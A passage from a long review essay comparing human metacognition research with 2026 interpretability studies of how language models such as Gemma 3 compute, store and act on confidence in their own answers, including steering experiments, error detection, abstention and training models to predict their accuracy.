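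More noise can also lower confidence. If the averages were −2 and +2 and the cut-offs −1 and +1, the same increase in noise would lower the share of high-confidence answers from 84 to 77 per cent. Noise should therefore raise confidence most often when the task is hard and people are reluctant to report high confidence.

Rahnev and colleagues compared this explanation with four others, including two in which one visual pathway affects both accuracy and confidence and another affects only accuracy. Added noise in a single pathway fitted the results best. Ko and Lau's account of blindsight also involves an out-of-date cut-off, but in their account the weakened signal rarely reaches the cut-off, whereas added noise makes the signal reach it too often.

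### Bias and sensitivity

The evidence that stimulation can change metacognitive bias is fairly good. Disturbing the visual areas raised confidence and lowered accuracy in both people and monkeys, and two experiments on the dorsolateral area changed confidence without changing accuracy. Rahnev also cites a 2025 experiment by Saccenti and colleagues that separated confidence from accuracy by passing a weak direct current through the scalp. These experiments need repeating with more people, especially because the two dorsolateral experiments changed confidence in opposite directions.

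The evidence that stimulation can damage metacognitive sensitivity is weaker. Three attempts by two groups to repeat the 2010 result with the original task have not convincingly succeeded. Lapate's experiment is the best evidence for such an effect because it had more participants and targeted the stimulation more accurately, but it used a different task and most of its p-values were only just significant. None of this is evidence against the frontal patients' much larger loss on the dot task, since 20 seconds of stimulation at a safe strength may disrupt the brain far less than removing the tissue.

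The test for causal coupling is to change the self-monitoring signal without changing the answer and see whether reported confidence follows. Shekhar and Rahnev came closest to this test, but their participants only gave ratings, so it is unclear whether those who felt less sure would also have checked their answers more or changed their minds. The researchers also couldn't tell how much each pulse had altered the signal, whereas researchers who steer a language model's confidence choose the size of the change.

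## The confidence signal inside a language model

Three studies from 2026 ran experiments similar to lesion and stimulation experiments on confidence in language models, by changing a model's activations at one layer and one position in the text. Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind led all three, which mainly used Gemma 3 27B, the company's freely downloadable model with 62 layers and 27 billion parameters. The first study traced how Gemma arrives at the confidence it states, the second examined how it detects its own errors, and the third examined whether confidence affects its decision to answer a question or decline.

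### Where stated confidence comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, had Gemma answer almost 8,000 trivia questions, and it got 77 per cent right. They then showed it each question again with its own answer, a line break, and instructions to rate, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", how likely the answer was to be correct. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well (AUROC 0.71).

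The two most important positions in this text are the post-answer position, which is the line break directly after the answer, and the final position, which is the last token of the instructions, where the model generates its rating. Activations at any position can't depend on later text, so those at the post-answer position can't depend on the instructions. If Gemma evaluated the answer as soon as it was complete, changing the activations at the post-answer position should change the rating. If it computed its confidence only on request, there would be no confidence signal at that position to change.

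To test this, the researchers averaged Gemma's activations over 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance", then took the difference between the two averages. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference could not simply reflect whether an answer was right. Adding it at the post-answer position raised Gemma's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25. The same changes at the final position also shifted the ratings, but only at later layers (30 to 35). They had no effect at the token right after the post-answer position. This order suggests that Gemma stores an evaluation just after the answer and retrieves it when giving a rating.

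The stored activations might still describe the answer itself, such as what kind of thing it names, and affect the rating only indirectly. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues transplanted activations from the post-answer position of one question into another question of similar length. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with the same level of confidence had much less effect, so the changes were not mainly due to disruption from inserting foreign activations. The activations therefore carried confidence from one question to another, even though the questions and answers were unrelated.

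In all these experiments the answer was already part of the text, so its accuracy could not change. Researchers who stimulate a person's brain have to measure accuracy to check that it hasn't changed. Fixing the answer makes the dissociation very clean, but it also means that these interventions can't show whether the signal would have affected Gemma's choice of answer.

The researchers also intervened one token before the answer, where the model generates the answer's first token. Steering the activations there, restoring them and replacing them with an average all had no effect on the confidence rating. These changes should have altered the rating if it were read from the process that chose the answer.

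### Why the effects are partial

For another test, the researchers deleted the content of the answer by replacing its tokens' initial activations with averages from other questions. On 200 questions where Gemma had been highly confident, its ratings collapsed to the lowest step. They then put back the original activations at a single position and layer, and measured

recovery = (restored rating − damaged rating) / (original rating − damaged rating).

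Restoring the post-answer position at layer 25 recovered 24.3 per cent of the drop in the rating, compared with −1.4 per cent for the next token. At that rate, a rating that had dropped from 0.85 to 0.05 would rise to about 0.24. The intervention closest to a lesion left the answer intact and replaced the activations at the post-answer position with their average over 100 other questions. This disrupted the ratings, but again only partly.

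One reason is that each intervention repaired or damaged only one position at one layer. Another is that the information takes more than one route. The researchers mapped these routes by preventing chosen positions from reading others. When no later position could read the last token of the answer, half of the ratings changed. When only the post-answer position could read it, 20 per cent changed. When the same two restrictions were applied to the whole answer, the figures were 70 and 40 per cent. The post-answer position therefore passes on much, but far from all, of what the rating depends on.

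The route from there to the final position was harder to find. Blocking it had no effect at first, probably because the instructions contained more than a hundred tokens that could relay the information. With much shorter instructions, blocking it changed about 21 per cent of ratings, compared with about 10 per cent for a control. Preventing the final position from reading the question and answer directly had no more effect than the control, so Gemma does not seem to evaluate the answer from scratch when it gives a rating.

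The researchers also measured how far each intervention moved Gemma's activations, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. Activations for different questions normally had a similarity of at least 0.998. The weaker steering kept the similarity at about that level, but the stronger steering lowered it to 0.992. That is outside the normal range, although the paper describes all its interventions as within it. Steering the next token moved the activations about as far without changing the ratings, so general disruption is still an unlikely explanation.

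The post-answer position also holds more than a summary of the answer's probabilities. Six such summaries, including the average and the lowest probability among the answer's tokens, together explained 10 per cent of the variation in Gemma's ratings. Activations at the post-answer position explained a further 38 per cent. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But the average probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.75, so some of the extra 38 per cent may reflect habits or biases in how Gemma rates answers rather than whether the answers are right.

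Probes also detected confidence information at positions where steering had no effect, including the token after the post-answer position. With probes alone, researchers could have placed the signal almost anywhere after the answer.

### Catching its own mistakes

In the second study, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 7,227 trivia questions, of which it answered 75.5 per cent correctly. They showed it each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no. Gemma answered yes for 98 per cent of its correct answers, but also for 68 per cent of its wrong ones.

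Counting a confirmed correct answer as a hit and a confirmed wrong answer as a false alarm gives a respectable d' of 1.67. Gemma still missed two out of three errors because its cut-off for rejecting an answer was so high. With the same d' and a neutral cut-off, it would have caught about 80 per cent of its errors, but would also have rejected about 20 per cent of its correct answers. Gemma's confirmations, like GY's denials, therefore understate the information available inside the system.

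Gemma was much stricter with some wrong answers written by another model. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, invent wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions and presented them to Gemma as "the candidate's answer". Gemma accepted 31 per cent of the plausible ones, 11 per cent of the clearly wrong ones and 2 per cent of those from an unrelated subject, compared with 59 per cent of its own errors on the same set of questions. The gap may not be favouritism, because Gemma made its own errors on questions where its knowledge failed, whereas most of the invented answers were to questions it could answer correctly. To isolate favouritism, researchers would have to present the same wrong answers both as Gemma's own and as the candidate's.

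The main analysis tested what predicts which errors Gemma will flag. It looked only at errors because, across all answers, a signal could predict Gemma's verdicts just by tracking which answers were right. The average probability of the answer's tokens did not predict which errors Gemma would flag (AUROC 0.48). The confidence Gemma had stated earlier did (0.74), and a probe on the post-answer position did better (0.96). Other analyses in the paper give 0.53, 0.70 and 0.89, which support the same conclusion.

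These figures describe how well each signal predicts Gemma's verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct. Across all answers, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly Gemma favoured "yes" over "no", but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct. Since the post-answer position comes before the request to check the answer, Gemma had largely reached its verdict before the request.

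Kumaran and colleagues infer a second-order architecture because Gemma rejected some of its answers and replaced them with better ones. Gemma always picked the most probable token, so the signal that produced the original answer could not have favoured a different one. The researchers compare this to the difference between recalling a name and recognising it. A person may say the wrong name and realise the mistake on hearing it, because recognition uses the same memories in a different way.

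A low probability can itself be a warning, which weakens the argument from token choice. The finding about errors is stronger because it shows that answer probabilities, at least when averaged, don't explain which errors Gemma flags. But it doesn't rule out Fleming and Daw's postdecisional model, in which the same kind of evidence keeps arriving after the choice. By the post-answer position, Gemma has processed the whole answer alongside the question, which may amount to further processing of the same knowledge.

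The experiments also don't show that Gemma has inside information about how it produced an answer. It judged GPT-4o's wrong answers the same way it judged its own, using a question and an answer that any other model could read. This fits the second-order model, in which judging one's own answer takes the same computation as judging someone else's.

Repairing and damaging single positions showed how the signal affects error detection. On 1,000 questions, deleting the content of the answer lowered d' from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the post-answer position at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering 74 per cent of the loss, but damaging that position alone had hardly any effect.

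| Activations replaced with an average at layer 27 | d' |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Post-answer position | changes by only 0.06 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.31 |

Replacing both did far more harm than the separate effects would suggest, so each position seems to hold a copy of much the same evaluation. Science Trends gave a similar explanation for the patients who kept their self-monitoring after losing anterior prefrontal tissue, but no one could remove the supposed backup in those patients, as the researchers could in Gemma. The result for the last token of the answer is harder to interpret, though, because replacing it also damages the answer the model is supposed to evaluate.

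Finally, the researchers asked Gemma for its best answer, and its accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 per cent. It changed 97 per cent of the errors it had flagged and 27 per cent of those it had confirmed as correct. The request included Gemma's earlier verdict, so although these changes look like a self-monitoring signal guiding behaviour, Gemma may have changed an answer because the request labelled it wrong.

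When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new answer was correct about a third of the time, whether or not Gemma had flagged the error. Its stated confidence did not predict which new answers were correct (AUROC 0.52). The probe did slightly better, at 0.61, so the post-answer position may contain some information about whether Gemma knows the right answer. The evidence was stronger for the invented wrong answers, where the probe scored between 0.81 and 0.86.

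### Answering or declining

The third study tested the link from confidence to behaviour more directly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers. They recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen answer and rescaled it to match the model's accuracy on other questions. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option of not answering. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

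GPT-4o declined 57 per cent of the questions. Its confidence in the first round, before it had the option to decline, was the best predictor of which ones it declined. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or the amount of relevant material on Wikipedia. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77 per cent.

GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions, but its accuracy rose only from 63.7 per cent overall to 69.1 per cent on the questions it answered. If it would have given the same answers as in the first round, it would have been right on about 60 per cent of the questions it declined. Its confidence strongly affected which questions it answered, but did much less to prevent mistakes.

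To change confidence directly, the researchers steered Gemma at the last token before its answer. They averaged over layers 30 to 40 and used 500 questions that they had not used to build the steering direction. Gemma declined 28.2 per cent of the questions without steering, 66.5 per cent with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0 per cent with the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2 per cent under low-confidence steering to 53.7 per cent under high-confidence steering.

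Steering could have had this effect in two ways. It could have changed Gemma's confidence, or it could have changed the rule that turns confidence into a decision, like a driver who reads the fuel gauge correctly but decides to stop for petrol earlier. The researchers tried to separate the two with a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into the parts that pass through intermediate steps. They measured two such steps on each question:

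- Confidence shift: how much steering raised the probability of the best real answer, minus how much it raised the probability of the option to decline.
- Policy shift: how much steering changed the chance of declining at a given level of confidence, estimated from curves fitted with and without steering.

Each unit of steering towards high confidence changed the log-odds of declining by −0.82, which more than halves the odds. Of this effect, −0.55 (67 per cent of the total) passed through the confidence shift, −0.22 (26 per cent) through the policy shift, and −0.32 through neither. These parts add up to more than the total because effects on log-odds aren't simply additive, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

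There is a more serious problem with the steering direction. The researchers built it by contrasting questions with a large and a small margin, where

margin = probability of the best real answer − probability of declining.

Gemma always picks the most probable option, so it declines exactly when this margin is negative. A direction built from margins may therefore include a push towards or away from declining, as well as any signal of confidence. The confidence shift has the same flaw because it measures the change in the margin. Finding that steering works mainly by changing the margin is therefore close to finding that it works by changing the decision.

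Kumaran and colleagues defend their method by arguing that a steering direction should come from the setting in which researchers apply it. They also used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly. That keeps actual refusals out of the comparison, but the probability of declining still averaged 0.27 in the low-margin group and 0.12 in the high-margin group. A direction built from the first round, when Gemma had no option to decline, would be more convincing, as would the direction for stated confidence from the first study.

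That second test would also show whether the studies are about the same signal. In the first study, steering just before the answer did not affect stated confidence, yet the third study steered Gemma at this position and changed its decisions. The tasks differ, since a multiple-choice question lists the possible answers and the model can evaluate them before choosing. In that setting, probes could decode both stated confidence and answer probabilities from the position before the answer. But causal coupling requires that changing one signal alters both the report and the behaviour, and so far Kumaran's group has shown these two effects in separate experiments at different positions.

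The best evidence that behaviour depends on more than answer probabilities is correlational. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would decline after accounting for answer probabilities, although it was a poorer guide to which answers were right.

### Telling a model how sure to be

The researchers also changed the decision rule by instruction. They told each model to decline whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100 per cent. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, and its first-round confidence still helped predict which questions it would decline. If C is its confidence in per cent, the fitted curve puts the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or decline at about

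threshold = 1.80 × C − 97.6.

A model that followed the instructions exactly would be equally likely to answer or decline when the threshold equalled its confidence, C. GPT-4o was far more cautious. It reached that point at a threshold of only 46 when its confidence was 80 per cent, and at 82 when its confidence was 100 per cent. It also responded too strongly to differences in its own confidence, with each extra point offsetting 1.8 points of threshold instead of the ideal 1. The corresponding figure was 0.66 for Gemma and 1.05 for DeepSeek.

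These results depend on how the instructions are worded. With the instructions that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma declined fewer than 5 per cent of the questions until the threshold reached 80. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and used one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100. They also left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it declined only 4 per cent of the questions when it had a free choice. So a model can have a usable confidence signal and still not use it unless the instructions are worded the right way.

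### A circuit for overconfidence

Gemma's ratings were reasonably accurate, but many models give high ratings to most of their wrong answers. Zhao, He and colleagues (*Wired for Overconfidence*, 2026) looked for the parts of a model that cause this overconfidence. They studied two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with the right one before asking for a confidence rating. They selected the cases where the replacement made the model much less confident, and traced which internal connections accounted for the difference. They measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured six high numbers, such as 90, over six low ones, such as 10.

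In Qwen, a circuit of 3,000 connections, out of about 528,000, reproduced more than 70 per cent of the effect. Cutting the equivalent connections in each model removed 74 to 79 per cent of its preference for high numbers. The most important components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and many were the same across different sets of questions. In Qwen, they overlapped little with the components that retrieved the answer.

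Zhao and colleagues then steered ten of these components away from overconfidence. They measured the result with expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. On one set of questions, this error fell from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. The improvements on a multiple-choice test were smaller. Moderate steering usually worked best.

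A lower calibration error does not mean a model is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 20 per cent of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 20 per cent has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. The steering clearly reduced metacognitive bias, but the calibration error can't show whether it improved metacognitive sensitivity.

A control experiment on Qwen suggests that the circuit does not respond to whether an answer is right. The researchers replaced Qwen's wrong answers with four kinds of substitute. One of those wrong answers was "architect", which Qwen had given when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation.

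| Substitute | Example | Average change in preference for high numbers | Top ten components shared with the original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

All four lowered confidence by about the same amount. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit raises confidence in any answer the model gives, true or false.

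This is hard to reconcile with the evaluation that Kumaran's group found in Gemma, which was related to whether the answer was right. Part of the difference probably comes from how Zhao and colleagues chose their cases. They looked only at errors where showing the model the right answer made it less confident, so they were likely to find a circuit that does not detect right answers. When they repeated the search on errors where the right answer made the model more confident, they found a different circuit that shared none of its top ten components with the first.

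The two groups also looked at different stages. Zhao's circuit acts at the final position, where the model produces its rating, while the evaluation in Gemma forms earlier, just after the answer. A model could therefore store a fairly good evaluation and then inflate it when producing the rating. In that case, a probe on the post-answer position could be more reliable than the model's own rating. Testing this would require measuring both stages in the same model on the same questions.

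Both groups studied Qwen 2.5 7B. Its calibration error was 0.06 on Kumaran's trivia questions, with confidence ratings in words, and about 0.65 on one of Zhao's question sets, with ratings from 0 to 99. The same model can seem well calibrated or very overconfident, depending on the questions and the rating scale.

### Longer reasoning and other tasks

Most of these experiments used short factual questions and models that had to answer without first reasoning in writing. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It rated about 92 per cent of its answers "Almost certain". Swapping activations at the post-answer position still changed its ratings, but replacing those activations with an average had no more effect than a control. Probes found information about confidence throughout the reasoning, most of all in its last token, so the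 model could probably get that information from other positions.

The error-detection results changed more when the task changed. Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When Gemma had answered "neither", its d' for judging those answers was only 0.53. Among its errors, stated confidence barely predicted which ones it would flag (AUROC 0.57). Of the answers it confirmed, it had been more confident in the wrong ones than in the right ones. Yet a probe on the post-answer position still predicted Gemma's verdicts well across these items (AUROC 0.87).

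The evidence also comes from few models. All the interventions on activations used models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and no other group has yet applied Kumaran's methods to different models. Overseers often want to know about much longer work, such as a program that a model has spent hours writing. Such work has no single answer, so there is no single position after the answer to examine. If Magistral is typical, the model's evaluation of the work would be spread across much of the text.

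## What a model's confidence tracks, before and after training

Gemma can evaluate its own answers, but so could any other model given the same questions and answers. Gemma's confidence might therefore depend mostly on features of the question, such as its length, and have little to do with Gemma in particular.

Researchers have to compare models to separate a model's knowledge of the question from its knowledge of itself, because different models get different questions wrong. If confidence reflects what a particular model knows, a model that is confident on a question where another is not should also be more likely than the other to answer it correctly.

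### Twenty models and one scale of difficulty

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) compared 20 models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks. Two covered mathematics, and the others covered general knowledge, academic subjects, law and scientific programming. Before attempting each question, the models had to predict, yes or no, whether they could answer it.

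The researchers first looked at how much the models agreed about which questions were hard. Counting matching answers would be misleading, because some models answer yes much more often than others. Suppose two models rank 100 questions in the same order of difficulty, but one answers yes to the easiest 80 and the other to the easiest 40. They disagree on 40 questions, but in every case the first model answers yes and the second answers no, which is a sign that they rank difficulty the same way.

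Moran and Whiting's method uses this clue. It treats each yes or no as a hidden score above or below the model's own cut-off, estimates how closely the models' scores are correlated, and looks for a few underlying scales, or factors, that could explain the correlations. For general knowledge, a single scale accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation. The academic and legal questions also had a dominant scale, though a weaker one. On these subjects, the models mostly agreed on which questions were harder but differed in how hard a question had to be before they answered no, which is a difference in metacognitive bias. The method's assumptions failed for mathematics and programming, so the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

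The shared scale was a rather poor guide to which questions the models got right. For general knowledge, it correlated at 0.59 with a similar scale built from the models' results. The correlation fell to 0.23 without the questions that nearly all the models got right, got wrong or gave the same yes or no to. For law, it was close to zero with or without those questions.

The researchers then compared the models in pairs. For each question, they noted which model was more confident and which did better, and measured how well the two differences matched on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The average was 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.025 and 0.072 for the two mathematics benchmarks.

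Even these small figures may overstate the models' self-knowledge. If one model says no to every question and gets every question wrong, comparing a second model with it only measures how well the second model's confidence tracks its own accuracy. A sense of difficulty shared by both models is enough to produce that match. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except one of the two in mathematics.

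The exception came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason at length. The reasoning models often solved the problem while deciding whether they could, then answered yes or no based on how it went. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, which they define as judging an ability without using it. A judgment made this way can still help someone decide whether to trust the answer, but it takes about as much work as doing the task. It is less clear why the relationship was not significant between two reasoning models, since their confidence should still differ when only one gets stuck.

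The models also made these judgements before answering, so they could not have used an evaluation like the one Gemma stores after an answer. The results are stronger evidence about predicting success than about catching errors.

### What a yes or no leaves out

A model will say yes whether it is barely confident or certain, so a single answer hides most of the variation in confidence. To recover some of it, Moran and Whiting picked a typical model for each benchmark, asked it about every question 20 times with some randomness in its output, and used the share of yeses as its confidence. They compared this share with the average of all the models' single answers and with a simple classifier. The classifier used features of the question and of the reasoning the model wrote before its yes or no, such as its length and how often it contained words like "maybe" and "stuck". The table gives the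 AUROC of each method for predicting whether the model would be right.

| Benchmark | Model | Its own share of yeses | Average of all models | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Law | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
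| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The average of all the models' judgements usually predicted a model's results better than the model's own judgement did. This alone doesn't show that the models lack self-knowledge, because part of the advantage may come from averaging, which reduces noise. The classifier also had an advantage because the researchers trained it on a record of which answers were right. But the classifier's success in law suggests that Gemini's reasoning contained clues to its errors that its yes-or-no answers did not reflect.

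### Reading activations instead of answers

Activations might reveal finer differences than a yes-or-no answer can. They might also show whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about its own states that an observer could not recover from the model's inputs alone.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict from a question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama did no better than Qwen, with 77.6 per cent of its predictions right against Qwen's 78.2 per cent. But Llama answers about 78 per cent of such questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well, and this comparison could easily miss a small advantage for Llama.

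Another problem is that the models Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) studied in *Masked by Consensus* were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions, so anything in one model's activations that predicts its own success will usually predict the other's too. They trained probes to predict a model's success from its own activations or from another model's, then tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

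On factual questions, the probes on a model's own activations now did slightly better. For Gemma 2 9B on one set of trivia questions, the AUROC was about 0.53 with its own activations and 0.50 with the best alternative. The probes had no such advantage in mathematics. This way of choosing questions may exaggerate the gap, because on every one of them, whatever predicts the other model's success gives the wrong prediction for this model. Still, a gap would be hard to explain if the activations contained nothing specific to the model. Models may therefore have a little private information about which facts they can recall, but too little to show up in the yes-or-no answers that Moran and Whiting collected.

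### Judgements about language

Confidence in an answer depends on facts about the world as well as on the model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, studied grammar because researchers can read what a model "knows" about it directly from the model's probabilities. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical feature, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". They measured each model's preference both by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two sentences and by asking it which was better or whether each was acceptable.

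If a model has privileged access to its probabilities, its judgements should match its own probabilities better than another model's. But any model resembles itself more than it resembles a very different one, so the fairest comparison is with a nearly identical model. Some of the models differed only in their random starting values before training. The researchers analysed 294 pairs of sentences, leaving out those on which nearly all the models agreed.

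Researchers asked models which sentence was grammatical and also compared the probabilities the models gave each sentence. Both methods usually picked the grammatical sentence, but the strength of a model's preference when asked was only weakly correlated with its probabilities, never above 0.25. Its judgements matched its twin's probabilities about as well as its own. After the researchers accounted for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than another model's.

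One objection is that a question about grammar is about English, not the model, since a person can call a sentence grammatical without considering how likely she would be to say it. Song and colleagues partly answer this with a second experiment, in which models chose the better next word for a text. Some of the texts were random strings of words with no right answer, so the models had little to go on except their own preferences, yet they still showed no advantage in judging themselves. The researchers had not trained the models for this task and acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better.

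### Keeping an answer and asking for help

Self-monitoring is more useful if it changes what a model does. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested this in 20 models with 524 questions on six kinds of task. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it was right. The main score, called the withdraw delta, is

withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn.

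Five models kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90 per cent of its answers, although nearly all of them were right. Eight models had an average delta of at least 15 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, at 39. As with Nelson and Narens's students, the score can't show whether a model that keeps every answer has failed at monitoring or at control.

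In one of the tasks, models also had to choose beforehand whether to answer without help, take a hint or decline. A correct answer earned full credit without help and half credit with a hint, and declining earned a quarter. Across the 20 models, the withdraw delta correlated at only 0.17 with how often they answered without help. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.29 to 0.57, so the two could be unrelated or fairly closely related. Cacioli relies more on individual cases. Sonnet was good at withdrawing its wrong answers but answered without help 99 per cent of the time, while Gemma 27B had a delta of only 11 points but answered without help just 36 per cent of the time.

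These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Even if a hint guaranteed the right answer, asking for one would be worthwhile only when the chance of being right without it was below 50 per cent. Judging by its score, Sonnet got only about six of its 71 unaided answers wrong, so it had little reason to ask for help. Its high delta is also unreliable, because it depends heavily on number problems, where the delta was 93 points but Sonnet made only about two errors. Without that task, its average delta would be about 26 points instead of 39.

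Binary choices may also measure a habit of answering one way. A follow-up paper, *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026), concluded that the data from four of the 20 models were not worth interpreting as self-monitoring. DeepSeek R1, for example, withdrew 37 per cent of its correct answers while also betting that they were right. In the other 16 models, the average correlation between keeping an answer and its being correct was just 0.18. So monitoring and control may diverge in some models, but the battery doesn't establish that they do.

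### Training models to predict their own accuracy

If models' confidence is poor, developers could train it directly. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) tested this on ten fairly small open models, using multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to the correct option and called this its accuracy. They then trained the model to predict that number before answering, and tested it on topics left out of training. The medical test, for example, covered eye conditions, skin conditions and physiology.

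The researchers asked each model to state its percentage chance of being right. The average correlation between these estimates and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after.

The improvement is large, but the measuring method changed along with the training. The first figure comes from what the models wrote, and the second from a probe on their activations that the researchers trained along with the model. Some of the gain may come from information that was already in the activations but that the models didn't express in their writing. Testing a probe on the unmodified models would show how much. The training also left the models unable to answer questions, so the predictions came from a modified copy of each model, not from the version that did the task. The result is therefore evidence about what a model can learn about its accuracy, but not about whether it monitors itself as it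 works.

### Consistent answers and correct ones

Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained predictions were tracking. One candidate was output consistency, which is how strongly a model's probabilities favour one option. With M options and probabilities p₁ to p_M,

consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_M log p_M).

H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. If the model gives every option the same probability, H equals log M and consistency is 0. If it gives one option all the probability, H is 0 and consistency is 1. The formula doesn't depend on which option is correct.

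A model has no direct access to the correct answer, but it might estimate its accuracy from its own probabilities. Suppose these are well calibrated, so that options it gives a probability of 0.6 are correct 60 per cent of the time. Each option i is then correct with probability pᵢ, and when it is correct, the model's accuracy is also pᵢ. The model's expected accuracy is therefore p₁² + … + p_M². The table applies both formulas to four-option questions on which A is correct.

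| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Consistency | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the model would pick the same wrong answer almost every time, yet its probabilities are as concentrated as in the first row. An estimate based only on this concentration must give both rows the same high confidence. The expected accuracy also can't fall below 0.25 with four options, just as confidence in a first-order model of a two-choice task can't fall below 0.5.

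The trained models showed this pattern on the medical questions. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The predictions never fell below 25 per cent, although the model's accuracy was lower than that on many questions because it kept choosing the same wrong option. A graph of predicted against actual accuracy is U-shaped, because predictions were high both for questions the model reliably got right and for many it reliably got wrong.

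In arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), so it had learned to give low predictions for many of the wrong answers it gave consistently.

### Near and far from the training data

The difference seems to depend on how close the test questions are to the training questions. The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, and the training included harder multiplication and easy addition. The medical and academic tests covered topics further from the training.

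To check this, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on every subject. They took the correlation between predictions and accuracy and subtracted the correlation between predictions and consistency, so a positive number means the predictions followed accuracy more closely than consistency.

| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic subjects and medicine | −0.14 |
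| Academic subjects or medicine | All subjects | −0.13 |

The models trained on arithmetic learned to recognise their confident errors in arithmetic, but not in other subjects. The researchers also measured how far about 38,600 test questions were in meaning from the nearest training questions. The greater the distance, the closer the predictions were to consistency rather than accuracy (r = 0.49). However, arithmetic was the only subject where the models tracked accuracy better on held-out questions, and it differs from the other subjects in more than its closeness to the training questions, since it requires no knowledge of facts.

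The order of learning also fits their explanation. In medicine and academic subjects, the predictions followed consistency early in training. Later, they matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the test questions. The models had apparently learned how well they did on particular questions, but not how to recognise other errors of the same kind.

A model's final activations determine its answer probabilities, so a probe there might simply be computing consistency from them. Yax and colleagues repeated the training with a probe halfway through the network. In medicine and academic subjects, the predictions tracked consistency as closely relative to accuracy as before. In arithmetic, the predictions had tracked accuracy more closely than consistency, but that difference almost vanished, which suggests that tracking accuracy relies on the later layers.

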